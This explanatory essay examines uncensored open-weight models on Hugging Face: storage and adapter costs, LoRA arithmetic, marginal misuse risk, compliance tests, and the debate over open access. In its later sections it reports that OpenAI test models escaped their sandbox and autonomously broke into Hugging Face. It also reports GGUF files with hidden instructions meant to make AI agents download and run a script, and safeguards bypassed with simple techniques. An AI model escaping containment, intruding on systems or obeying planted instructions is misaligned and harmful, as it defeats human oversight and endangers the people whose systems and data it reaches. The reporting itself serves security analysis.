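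This exactness matters because Hugging Face told Wang and colleagues that it would not accept a method that altered people's models. Speed shouldn't be a problem, since ZipLLM could restore 1,220 megabytes a second on a 48-core server, faster than most network connections could deliver them.

Within a family of related models, most of the differences were in the last few bits of the fraction, and the sign almost never changed. A small change in value can flip many bits, but this is uncommon. For example, the next BF16 number below 1 is about 0.996, and the two differ in eight of their sixteen bits, much as 1,000 and 999 have no digits in common.

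ZipLLM needs to know which base model to compare with. It first checks the model card and the configuration files. If they are missing or too vague, it compares the weights themselves with those of a few likely base models whose tensors have the same shapes. The measure it uses is the bit distance, which is the average number of differing bits per weight:

D = (1/n) × Σ H(wᵢ, ŵᵢ)

Here n is the number of weights, wᵢ and ŵᵢ are the weights at position i in the two models, and H is the number of bits in which those two weights differ. For the pair in the table, H is 1.

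Wang and colleagues calculated the distances between 311 models from the Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families and found that the models formed clear groups. Pairs from unrelated families were more than 6 bits apart. In a simulation, modified models were between 3.5 and 6 bits from their base. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, which Meta released as separate base models, were only about 4 bits apart.

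Wang and colleagues set the threshold at 4, which classified 93.5% of pairs correctly. According to their simulation, though, it could misclassify a heavily modified model.

A method like this could help a hub trace uncensored models, because renaming a model and deleting its description doesn't change the weights. It might identify the base model for some of the 6.3% of repositories where Garcia and colleagues could not. However, ZipLLM compares only weights in the same number format, so it can't directly match a 4-bit copy with a 16-bit original. Bit distance also doesn't show what a modification was for, since a version that never refuses could be as far from the base model as one trained to summarise legal documents.

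The savings on the sample of 1,742 models were much larger than with exact matching alone:

| Method | Space saved |
|---|---|
| Matching whole files | 3.8% |
| Matching layers (groups of tensors) | 7.5% |
| Matching tensors | 11.1% |
| Matching chunks | 12.1% |
| Matching files, then compressing each model separately | 34.6% |
| ZipLLM, first version | 49.5% |

Wang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *ZipLLM*, the version they presented at the networking conference NSDI, raised the saving to 54%.

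The advantage over Hugging Face's current system is probably smaller than it appears in the table, because Wang and colleagues assumed in 2025 that the hub did not compress models at all. But Hugging Face's *Xorb Formation & Serialization Format* describes compression of each chunk. The uploading program can first regroup the bytes so that similar ones are next to each other. In a 16-bit model, this groups the bytes that hold the exponents, which repeat often, and separates them from the fractions, which look almost random. Xet must therefore save somewhat more than the 12.1% it gets from matching chunks, although it still compresses each chunk without reference to the base model.

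The sample also differs from the typical uncensored model. It covered five popular families in safetensors, the usual format for full checkpoints, while most uncensored repositories hold GGUF or other compressed files. The 54% figure therefore applies best to the producers' originals, and much less clearly to what redistributors upload.

### Storing several precisions together

Wang and colleagues suggest that a hub could store only the full model and make a smaller, quantised copy whenever somebody asks for one. This would use computing time instead of disk space. The time needed depends on the method. In *QStore*, Shah, Li and Park (2025) found that a simple method quantised a model with 7 billion weights in under two seconds, while a more careful one took about seven minutes.

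QStore is an alternative file format that holds several versions of a model at once. It works because a quantised copy already contains much of the information in the original. At one setting, for example, the weights 1.2 and 1.3 both become 5 when quantised. A 5 therefore means the original weight was close to 1.25, and recording its exact value takes only a few more bits. QStore stores the quantised model together with these extra bits. Users who want the small version download only the quantised model, and those who want the original download the extra bits as well.

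Shah and colleagues tested their method on six models, each in a 16-bit and an 8-bit version. It shrank the two versions of Gemma 3 27B from a combined 72.7 gigabytes to 33.1. The best existing method needed 32.2 gigabytes for the 16-bit version alone, so storing the 8-bit version as well took less than one extra gigabyte. The other five pairs shrank by a similar amount, between 52% and 55%.

Shah and colleagues made the files up to 2.46 times smaller when they included a 4-bit version as well, but they tested this only on models with 3 and 7 billion weights. At that ratio, the three versions of the 27-billion-weight model would take up about 38 gigabytes instead of 94.5, and storing them would cost 46 cents a month instead of $1.13.

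A hub would find it harder to get such results with uncensored models. Shah and colleagues made all their quantised versions themselves, using two methods that GGUF files don't use. On a hub, the original and the copies are usually on different accounts, and redistributors use many different settings. The hub would have to work out which files belong together before combining them. Still, the approach doesn't require uploaders to change what they publish.

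### What storage costs can justify

Storage costs are a good reason for Hugging Face to limit very large accounts, charge them, or ask them to delete versions that nobody downloads. They don't justify treating uncensored models differently, because a gigabyte costs the same to store whichever model it holds, and uncensored models probably take up less than 1% of the space. A hub could use quotas to make uncensored models scarcer, but it would have to defend that as a safety measure.

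Cost is also a weak argument for making producers publish adapters, even though adapters save far more space than any compression method. In the sample of 1,742 repositories, the 388 that held adapters accounted for about 0.1% of the data. But if the 3,471 uncensored originals average 30 gigabytes, replacing them all with adapters would free only about 104 terabytes, worth $1,040 a month at $10 per terabyte. The hub could save about half of that with a system like ZipLLM. The redistributors' copies, which probably take up more space than the originals, would remain unless people stopped wanting models in a single ready-to-run file.

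Download traffic might be a better argument for adapters than storage. The uncensored GGUF version of Qwen3.8-27B that was trending in October 2026 had 1.73 million downloads. If each was a complete file of about 17 gigabytes, Hugging Face had sent out about 29 petabytes from a repository that costs very little to store. Deduplication doesn't help much, because someone who downloads a model for the first time needs all of it. An adapter would reduce the traffic, but only for people who already have the base model.

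## How an adapter replaces a full copy

An adapter for a model with a 54-gigabyte checkpoint might take up only 200 megabytes, but anyone using it also needs the base model.

Most adapters for language models use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a fine-tuning method that Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in *LoRA* (2021). It has since become the dominant way to fine-tune large models, according to *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026).

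### The arithmetic of LoRA

Most of a language model's weights are in matrices, which are tensors with rows and columns. Suppose a company wants a model to turn questions in plain language into database queries, one of the tasks Hu and colleagues tested. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every number in every matrix a little and produces a new model as big as the original.

If W is one of those matrices, the change that training makes to it is another matrix of the same size, so storing the change separately saves nothing by itself. Hu and colleagues suspected that the change could be much simpler than its size suggests. They had the training program build it by multiplying two thin matrices, B and A:

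W′ = W + BA

In the simplest case, B is a single column and A is a single row. Multiplying each number in the column by each number in the row fills a whole table. Here B is the column 1, 2, 3 on the left and A is the row 4, 0, 5 at the top:

| | 4 | 0 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 12 | 0 | 15 |

Multiplying a column of three numbers by a row of three produces a table of nine numbers from only six, but every row of the table is a multiple of the same row. Adding a second table made from another column and row allows a more varied pattern, and a third allows more still. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of such tables that add up to it. In LoRA, the person doing the training chooses a rank r in advance, and the change to a weight matrix must be a sum of at most r such tables.

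If W has m rows and n columns, B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The adapter therefore needs r(m + n) numbers for this matrix, while a full copy needs mn. For a matrix of 5,120 by 5,120 at rank 16:

full copy: 5,120 × 5,120 = 26,214,400

adapter: 16 × (5,120 + 5,120) = 163,840

The adapter has one number for every 160 in the full matrix. The saving shrinks as the rank rises. At rank 256 the ratio is 1 in 10, and at rank 2,560 the adapter is as big as the matrix.

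During training, W stays fixed and only B and A change. B starts as all zeros, so BA is zero and the model initially behaves exactly like its base. Training also needs less memory because it adjusts so few numbers. For GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, LoRA reduced that memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

The effect on GPT-3's storage was much larger. Its checkpoint took up 350 gigabytes, and an adapter for it took up 35 megabytes, or one ten-thousandth as much. A company with 100 adapted versions would need about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes. That example is five years old, and its LoRA adapter was especially small because Hu and colleagues used rank 4 and covered only two of the matrices in each layer. Adapters now often cover all the matrices.

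### Adapters, full deltas and merged checkpoints

A delta is any file that records only how a modified model differs from its base, and a LoRA adapter is one kind. A producer could also publish a compressed full delta, which records the exact difference for every weight. The usual alternative to both is a complete checkpoint, which a producer who has trained an adapter can make by merging it into the base. The sizes in the table are rough estimates for a model with 27 billion weights:

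| | LoRA adapter | Compressed full delta | Merged checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the publisher uploads | B and A for each matrix covered, with a short settings file | A compressed record of the difference at every weight | All the weights |
| What the user must already have | A compatible copy of the base model | The exact base checkpoint | Nothing |
| What happens on loading | The program loads the base and adds the adapter | The program rebuilds the full checkpoint, then loads it | The program loads it like any other model |
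| Size | Up to a few hundred megabytes | About 25 gigabytes | 54 gigabytes |

Hugging Face maintains PEFT (parameter-efficient fine-tuning), a widely used software library for adapters. Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format* explains that the library saves an adapter as a file of weights, a settings file and a model card. The settings file can name the base model and its revision, or exact version. When a user loads an adapter with Hugging Face's main software, the program reads the base model's name, loads that model and applies the adapter to it. The program doesn't have to alter W, because it can multiply its input by W and by BA separately and then add the results.

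A full delta is much bigger because it has to cover every weight. It can still be smaller than a checkpoint because, as Wang and colleagues found, most of the differences are zero or close to zero. The estimate of 25 gigabytes assumes a producer could match ZipLLM's average saving of 54%.

A full delta is larger than a LoRA adapter, but it can reproduce any modified checkpoint exactly, however the producer made it. The adapter can only store a change of limited rank.

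To merge an adapter, a program calculates W + BA once for each matrix and saves the result. Hu and colleagues point out that someone who still has B and A can subtract BA to get W back. A person who downloads only the merged checkpoint doesn't have B and A, so they can't switch the change off. Merging does make the model slightly faster, since the program no longer does the extra multiplication on each run.

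In *Autoresearch: Abliteration Without Redistributing the Model* (2026), Matt Suiche, who writes about AI security, proposed publishing uncensored versions as small files of changes instead of full copies. He compared a 30.9-gigabyte model with an 8.6-megabyte file, which is about 3,600 times smaller, so its size would hardly matter to a hub or an uploader.

### What producers and users would gain

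The most obvious saving is in upload time. On a connection of 50 megabits a second, a 54-gigabyte checkpoint takes about 2.4 hours to upload, and a 200-megabyte adapter takes about half a minute. A producer with a slow connection could publish many more models, or correct a faulty one without uploading the full checkpoint again.

Users gain most when they want several versions of the same model. Someone who downloads ten modified versions of a 27-billion-weight model as full checkpoints needs 540 gigabytes of disk space. With adapters of 200 megabytes each, they would need 56 gigabytes, including the base model. Someone who wants just one version and doesn't have the base model downloads slightly more than they would with a full checkpoint.

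Companies that run models for many customers already use adapters for this reason. A server can keep one base model in memory and attach a different adapter to each request. vLLM, a program for running models on servers, lists each adapter by name next to its base model, so customers can choose one as if it were a separate model. KServe's *LoRA Adapters for LLMInferenceService*, the documentation for a similar system, gives the time to switch between adapters as about 1 to 5 milliseconds.

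An adapter can also work with several quantised copies of its base. Quantisation changes each weight only slightly, so an adapter trained on the 16-bit model usually still works as intended on an 8-bit or 4-bit copy. Redistributors already publish quantised copies of popular ordinary models. One adapter could therefore serve people with different hardware, and nobody would have to quantise the uncensored version separately.

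The match is not perfect, though, because adding an adapter to a 4-bit base gives slightly different weights from merging first and then quantising the result. Some producers save memory by training the adapter on a quantised base, a method called QLoRA. Ollama's *Importing a Model* advised against using such adapters because most programs quantise models in different ways. An adapter trained on one quantised copy may partly correct for rounding errors that another copy doesn't have.

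A user can also switch an adapter off and have the original model back without downloading anything. With a merged checkpoint, the user has to download the original separately or keep both models on disk. A company could use the ordinary model for most of its work and attach the uncensored adapter only for a task that needs it, such as testing a content filter.

The base model also stays byte-for-byte identical to the developer's file, so users can compare its hash with the original's to confirm that nobody has tampered with it. The check doesn't cover the adapter, which could change the model in ways its producer doesn't mention, but users know that any change must come from the adapter.

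### An adapter fits one base model

B and A are trained to work with one particular W. Adding them to a different matrix produces weights that nobody has trained or tested. Ollama warned that using the wrong base would give "erratic results".

The software may not detect the mistake, because an adapter will often load as long as its matrices have the right shapes, and models from the same family can have identical shapes but different weights. The settings file should therefore name the base and its revision. Hugging Face recommends naming the base but doesn't include it in the minimum settings, and both of its published examples leave the revision empty. A producer can therefore publish an adapter without saying which model it is for. This omission would be more serious than in a full checkpoint, which works whether or not anyone knows its origin.

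Apple's experience shows how much work this dependence can create. Apple let app developers train adapters of about 160 megabytes each for the language model built into its devices. It updated that model along with its operating systems and told developers in *Foundation Models adapter training* to train a new adapter for each version of the toolkit. When a developer later asked on Apple's forum for a toolkit for version 27 of the operating systems, the reply in *Adapter Training Toolkit* was "we're no longer supporting adapters as of OS 27".

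The problem is less severe for open-weight models because users can keep an old base for as long as they like. Adapters still don't carry over to new models, so producers would have to make new ones each time Alibaba or Google released a new version, just as they now make new checkpoints. If a developer withdrew a base model from the hub, an adapter for it would be useless to anyone who couldn't get the base elsewhere. Hugging Face suggests storing the complete model when users can't get the base.

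### When a small adapter is not enough

How small an adapter can be depends partly on how complicated the change is. Hu and colleagues found that rank 1 or 2 could be enough for GPT-3, even though its largest matrices had a full rank of 12,288. On RoBERTa-large, an older model with 355 million weights, LoRA trained only 0.8 million numbers and averaged 89.0 on a set of language tests, compared with 88.9 for full fine-tuning.

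Later results were more mixed. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) summarises several of them. Across more than 100 tasks, LoRA scored an average of 1.96 points below full fine-tuning on T5-base, a small model from Google. The gap was wider for programming and mathematics. On Llama-2-7B, adapters of rank 16 and 64 did worse than full fine-tuning in both subjects. Rank 256 closed the gap when researchers trained the model on instructions and answers, but not when they continued its original training on large amounts of text. Some early reports that small adapters matched full fine-tuning were unreliable, because researchers had used the same data to choose their best checkpoint and to report its score.

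Differences in how much the model has to learn explain much of the disagreement. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, tested ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and searched for the best learning rate in each case. It found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized sets of instructions and reasoning problems. On larger sets, low-rank adapters kept up at first and then fell behind, apparently because they had run out of room for new information.

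Reinforcement learning needs much less adapter capacity because the model tries to solve a problem and learns only whether it succeeded. One experiment used about 10,000 math problems, with 32 attempts at each. If each attempt provides one bit of information, the model had at most 320,000 bits to learn. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B, with about 3 million numbers, did as well as full fine-tuning.

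*How Finite-Rank Bottlenecks Shape the Low-Rank Adaptation Landscape* (2026) also found a threshold. On three language tasks with a small Qwen model, adapters below a certain rank did clearly worse in training, while those at or above it came close to full fine-tuning. The experiment measured how well the model learned its training examples, which doesn't guarantee good results on new ones. *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* notes that raising the rank too far can make results on new examples worse, so a producer can't simply choose a very high rank to be safe.

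These experiments compare a newly trained adapter with a newly trained full model. Turning an existing full checkpoint into an adapter is harder, because the person who trained it had no reason to keep the change simple. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* cites an experiment in which capturing 90% of the variation in the change from full fine-tuning took 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter. For the 5,120 by 5,120 matrix, a file at 10 times rank 16 would still be about 6% of the full size, while one at 100 times would be 63% and still only an approximation.

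A low-rank adapter may do the same job as a fully fine-tuned model without reproducing its weights. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods produced weight matrices with very different structures. A producer who had fine-tuned a whole model could train a new adapter for the same purpose, but would have to test it as a new model. To publish the exact model people already use, the producer would need a full delta or a full checkpoint.

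Nobody has published an estimate of how many existing uncensored models could be stored as small adapters. Some producers who used fine-tuning probably trained with LoRA and merged the result, while others changed all the weights. Models that blend several others would also be difficult to store this way, because they are likely to differ from any one base in large and complicated ways.

### Adapters grow with the matrices they cover

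An adapter needs its own B and A for each matrix it changes. Hu and colleagues kept their adapters small by changing only some of the attention matrices, which a model uses to relate each word to the words before it. Thinking Machines got much better results by also changing the feed-forward matrices, which process each word separately and hold most of the weights. An adapter on the feed-forward matrices alone performed better than one on the attention matrices alone, even when both had about the same number of trainable weights.

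An adapter is larger when it covers all of a model's matrices. For Llama-3.1-8B at rank 256, an adapter for only the attention matrices has 0.25 billion numbers, while one for all matrices has 0.70 billion and takes up 1.4 gigabytes at 16 bits per number. The full checkpoint takes up about 16 gigabytes, but a 4-bit copy takes up only about 4, so a user with a small laptop might find the larger adapter surprisingly big. At rank 16, that adapter would shrink to about 88 megabytes.

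Published adapter sizes vary accordingly. Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation* lists a 6.3-megabyte adapter for a model with 350 million weights. KServe's guidance gives a range of 50 to 500 megabytes of graphics memory per adapter. Even at the top of that range, an adapter is less than 1% of the size of a 54-gigabyte checkpoint.

### Software support and the demand for one file

An adapter is useful only if the user's program can load it, and not every program can. Hugging Face acknowledges that there is "no generally agreed upon format for PEFT adapters". Different training programs give the same matrices different names, so someone may have to convert an adapter before another program can use it.

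Server software supports adapters best, but not for every model. Thinking Machines' *Build a PEFT LoRA Adapter* recommends adapters for vLLM and SGLang, a similar program. Neither program can use adapters with DeepSeek V3.1, a large Chinese model, so its users have to merge the adapter into the full model.

Adapter support in Ollama matters more for uncensored models because so many of the applications built on them mention Ollama. In May 2026, Ollama's guide explained how to import adapters and listed the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. It didn't list Qwen, the most popular Chinese family among producers. By November, the guide no longer had a section on adapters, and Ollama's *Modelfile Reference* no longer had an instruction for adding one. Ollama may have dropped the feature or only stopped documenting it, but a new user who follows the current instructions will import a complete model.

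Many users would prefer a complete model anyway. Most people who download a model have never trained one, and even those who have can have trouble with adapters. In a thread on Hugging Face's forum, *How to merge fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B*, a user who had fine-tuned a model to play theatrical characters wanted to run it in LM Studio, a desktop program, but couldn't work out how to combine the base model and the adapter into one file.

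Redistributors could easily help such users. PEFT can merge an adapter automatically, and accounts such as mradermacher already convert models on request. If they merged the popular adapters and uploaded the results in several sizes, the hub would again store full copies and lose most of the saving.

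## What easy access changes for misuse and for legitimate work

Publishing a ready-made uncensored model saves other people the work of making one. That work was already cheap before Heretic automated it. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* cites a team that removed most of the safety training from a model with 70 billion weights for under $200, using 2024 technology. A finished copy adds little for people who already know how to do this, but it may help others a lot if the model is good enough for what they want to do.

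### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of publishing a model is the extra harm people do because it is available. It leaves out whatever they would have done anyway by other means. A simple way to write it is:

marginal risk = N × (p₁ − p₀) × H

N is the number of people who attempt a harmful act, p₁ is the share who succeed with the model available, p₀ is the share who succeed without it, and H is the average harm per success. Suppose 1,000 people attempt a certain fraud, and the model raises the success rate from 5% to 6%. Only 10 of the 60 successful frauds happened because of the model, even though all 60 fraudsters may have used it. N could also rise if the model's availability leads more people to try.

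The surveys of uncensored models don't give values for any of these terms. The formula is still useful because anyone who uses it to discuss risk has to say what people would do without the model.

They would have several options even if every uncensored model disappeared from every hub. The base models and the tools for modifying them would remain. People also trick hosted models into answering. In June 2026 the US government blocked the distribution of two Anthropic models after reports that someone had got around the cyber safeguards on one of them, according to *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026). Venice.ai sells access to an uncensored model on its own servers for $0.20 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input, so its customers don't need to download anything. Such offers were rare in October 2025, when Sokhansanj found one uncensored model among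 the 529 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models.

### A novice, a criminal and a researcher

Easy access saves novices the most effort, because Ollama lets them install an uncensored model with one command, without knowing how it was made. But they can run only models that fit on their computer, often those with 3 to 8 billion weights. A model of that size can write a convincing phishing email, but it is much less likely to find a way into a well-defended network.

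Many novices probably never visit a hub. Garcia and colleagues found 110 applications that mention Telegram, a messaging service where people can message a bot that runs an uncensored model as they would a friend. Only the person who runs the bot needs a copy of the model, and that person may well have the skill to modify one.

A capable criminal gains little from easy access except some time. Some criminals didn't need a modified model at all. Lin and colleagues cite reports that WormGPT, a chatbot advertised on underground forums, ran on GPT-J, which had no refusal training to remove.

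Organised criminals may care more about privacy than about refusals. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy. In Saxe's view, the big change would come from AI agents that criminals run privately and supervise through each stage of a break-in. No provider could watch these agents or cut them off. Criminals would get this privacy from having the weights of a capable model. An uncensored copy would help them further only if the original refused to help and they couldn't remove the refusals themselves.

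But even a weak uncensored model could be useful to them. In an experiment Sokhansanj describes, researchers had an uncensored model write basic malware, then used a more capable model with its safeguards intact to turn the malware into ransomware.

Security researchers, like capable criminals, could modify a model themselves, and a public copy saves them a few hours. Researchers also have another reason to want public copies: several teams can test the same weights. Sokhansanj's study needed public copies, since models made in a private lab would not have shown how the ones on Hugging Face behave.

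### Willingness and ability

Compliance tests measure whether a model will answer a request but don't measure the quality of the answer. In Sokhansanj's test, the modified models complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. Nearly all the requests were plain, with no attempt to trick the model. GPT-5 scored the responses, and partial answers counted as compliance. On a sample of 300 responses, its judgement of whether the model had complied matched Sokhansanj's 99.7% of the time.

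The gap in compliance between modified and unmodified models was especially large for requests for harmful instructions, such as phishing scripts. Modified models complied with more than 75% of these requests, while unmodified models complied with almost none. The gap was smallest for requests for biased content.

A model that gives useless instructions for a crime scores the same as one that gives good instructions. Size made no consistent difference to scores, and a model with about 14 billion weights came sixth, ahead of many larger ones. If the test had measured ability, the larger models should have done better. Some requests also tested compliance with Chinese rules on matters such as "social stability", so a model could raise its score by answering questions that would be legal elsewhere.

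Compression doesn't seem to restore refusals, so redistributors' compressed copies answer harmful requests about as often as the originals. Lin and colleagues found that a sample of compressed models answered 68.1% of harmful requests, compared with 71.9% for the uncompressed models they came from.

The best recent evidence on ability comes from tests of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), working at Anthropic, asked the model to write exploits for known flaws in web browsers. An exploit is a program that uses a flaw in software to break into it. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, or 12% (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 56. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview five months earlier, it considered the model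 dangerous enough to give only to selected defenders.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells access to closed models, so it has an interest in concluding that open models are risky. However, two weeks earlier, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had also found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks.

The 12% result is weak evidence about uncensored copies in particular. Fasano and colleagues got past the original model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on Claude models with safeguards. Even at 64%, an attacker who kept trying would need fewer than two attempts on average, if each attempt had the same chance of success. Stokel-Walker reports that, in a separate test, a version of GLM-5.3 without its restrictions complied with every harmful request. Such a version is more convenient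 for an attacker, but Z.ai had already created most of the extra risk by releasing the original.

Uncensoring makes a bigger difference to a model that refuses reliably. In Sokhansanj's test, the unmodified Qwen models were among the most reluctant to answer, while the modified ones were consistently among the most willing. The open-weight models that are best at hacking do not currently have the best safeguards. If a developer released a model that combined strong hacking ability with strong safeguards, an uncensored copy would matter much more.

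Base models are also improving quickly. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, had cyber abilities similar to those of a Claude model from February. In the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, recent open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Tests of small models in 2025 may therefore understate what an uncensored model can do now.

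### What modification costs in quality

Editing a model's weights to remove refusals can damage its other abilities. In Sokhansanj's test, 0.6% of the modified models' responses were errors and 2.6% were nonsense, such as endlessly repeated words. The unmodified models produced neither. With 20 models and 50 requests each, the modified models failed in about 32 of 1,000 responses. Compression may have caused some of these failures, because the modified group included compressed (quantised) copies.

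Sokhansanj concludes that people can remove refusals without giving up capability, and cites earlier research in which modified models scored about as well as before on general tests. That seems roughly right for a chatbot. But the compliance test didn't check whether answers were correct, so it could have missed subtler damage.

A small loss matters more when a model works as an agent. If each step had a 3.2% chance of failing and the agent couldn't recover, it would complete a 50-step task only about 20% of the time (0.968⁵⁰ ≈ 0.20). This estimate is pessimistic because real agents can often retry, but it suggests that a producer who wants to sell or advertise a model for long hacking tasks has to test more than its refusal rate.

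### What people build with uncensored models

Garcia and colleagues found 1,643 applications on GitHub, of which 37% are uncensored chatbots, 16% are cybersecurity tools and 16% are programs that process documents. They classed 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious and the other 1,232 as ambiguous, meaning that people could use them for good or bad purposes.

The classification had no label for legitimate applications, so the 75% includes some that are probably harmless. The malicious group is also broad, covering hacking, fraud and malware as well as "content that specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could describe a lot of erotic fiction. Only nine of the applications were dedicated malware generators. An AI classifier assigned the labels, and no human checked them.

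Few of the applications seem to be popular. Together they had about 11,600 stars on GitHub, an average of seven each, and a few projects had most of them. The 25% is a share of the software people have written, and it doesn't measure how many crimes anyone committed with that software.

Lin and colleagues confirmed 52 web applications that ran on uncensored models. Of these, 37 offered erotic role-play, 15 offered general uncensored chat, 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code, and 8 offered erotic storytelling, with some serving more than one purpose. Most of the 52 also let users choose ordinary or closed models.

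Their study of cybercrime counts erotic role-play and storytelling as malicious services. Much of this material is legal in many countries when it involves only adults, but some of it is clearly harmful. Muah.AI, a role-play service with over 14,000 active users and subscriptions from $19.99 a month, used two Dolphin models under its own names. It reportedly hosted role-play prompts about child sexual abuse. The company banned such prompts and began removing them, but some users reworded theirs to get past the rules.

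The researchers also found 32 listings about uncensored models on three underground forums. Experienced members were teaching newcomers to build substitutes for paid criminal chatbots such as WormGPT. This is some of the best evidence that downloadable models help novices, because the instructions are much more useful when a suitable model is easy to download. It doesn't show whether any of the newcomers later attacked anyone.

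### How much harm has come to light

By 6 October 2026, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Blanco credits this observation to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thinks it weakens the case for banning open models.

It does count against predictions of an immediate wave of attacks. But victims often can't tell which model an attacker used. When an AI agent broke into Hugging Face in July, the company had more than 17,000 recorded events to study and still couldn't identify the model. The public learned which model it was only because OpenAI came forward, which a criminal group would have no reason to do.

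Some of the clearest threats so far are to the people who download uncensored models. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that researchers at Malspark found malicious GGUF files in five repositories. Two contained a Windows trojan, a harmful program disguised as something else. The other three contained hidden instructions meant to make AI agents download and run a script. Most of the five had "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names, and one used huihui-ai's name but was on a different account.

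Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November, but one of the files was still on Ollama, where it had 173 downloads. Someone who modifies an official model at home doesn't run this risk. It falls mostly on novices, who are also the least likely to notice a fake.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

People who want fewer restrictions on AI models now often cite the July intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the attacker got in through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and other credentials, and spent a weekend moving through several internal systems. An autonomous AI agent carried out the whole attack.

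Hugging Face's security team first tried to analyse the attacker's log with leading AI models hosted by other companies, which meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands. The providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers and finished in hours what would normally take days. Running the model in-house also meant that no outside company received the data, including the stolen credentials mentioned in the log.

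Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told Forlini that open models "let us do that work without asking anyone's permission". He argued that attackers ignore safeguards, so defenders need the same capabilities. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, went further and said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones would do. Simon Willison wrote on his blog that the episode made a strong case that unequal access to models hurts security.

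Other defenders have had similar trouble. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused a team's security requests, including one to scan a program called OpenWorker.

These cases support access to open weights, but they are much weaker evidence for uncensored versions. The model Hugging Face named was Z.ai's original, and it did the work in July without anyone removing its refusals. CAISI had described its safeguards as mixed, which may explain why that wasn't necessary. With a stricter open-weight model, the team might have needed an uncensored copy, or might have had to make one during an emergency, which is a reasonable argument for keeping one ready.

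Hugging Face was more careful than some of the people who cited it. It advised that, before an incident, defenders choose and test a model they could run themselves, and added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

The attacker wasn't using an uncensored download either. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that models OpenAI was testing had escaped from their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. The incident shows what capable agents can do, but it isn't evidence of how people use the models on a public hub.

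Companies that host models could solve part of the problem by placing fewer restrictions on approved defenders. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, and according to Fasano and colleagues the participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. But a small company dealing with a break-in may not have approval, may not want to send its passwords to anyone, and may not have the hardware to run a large open-weight model. In the comments on Hugging Face's disclosure, one reader asked whether Qwen3.6-27B would be good enough for smaller organisations, and another replied that four small desktop AI computers could run GLM-5.2.

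### The disagreement over access

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that Hugging Face's collection of uncensored models was "a natural magnet for the bad guys". Woodward accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he distinguishes that from offering the results to everyone. In the formula, his argument concerns how many people try and how many novices succeed. The GitHub data give it some support, because developers favour the models that are easiest to install, but the data don't measure how many of those developers would do harm.

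Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who created Heretic, takes the opposite view. He told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals "turns a model into an answering machine" and does nothing more. This description fits most of the chat, document and role-play applications fairly well, but it fits less well when an uploader advertises a model for attacks. The creators of one uncensored GLM-5.3 model on Hugging Face describe it as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and claim that it produced working ransomware in tests. Criminals would want such a model, and professional security testers might too.

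Weidmann calls safety training "censorship", and many users also object to a developer deciding for everyone what a model may discuss. This objection is easiest to understand for political subjects. One of the most liked models on Lin and colleagues' list is r1-1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that the American company Perplexity retrained to answer questions censored in China. People who approve of that change may still dislike a model that explains how to commit fraud, but a count of uncensored models can include both models.

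Fiction is another common reason. Writers complain when a model won't write violent or sexual scenes, and the descriptions of 2,369 models on the same list mentioned adult storytelling. Only 413 mentioned offensive cybersecurity, and 390 mentioned medical advice or anatomy. Uploaders wrote these descriptions, so the counts reflect what they thought would attract users rather than how people used the models.

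Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research helped make abliteration possible, told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn." That is understandable, because tests have shown that uncensored models will help with harmful requests and that skilled users can do serious damage with the best open-weight models, but nobody yet knows how many extra crimes result from ready-made copies.

Delaying bad actors' access to dangerous models can be valuable even if the delay doesn't last, because defenders can use a few months to find and repair flaws before attackers have equally good models. A column in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls keeping such models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urges governments to work on better cybersecurity instead. Governments should probably do that in any case.

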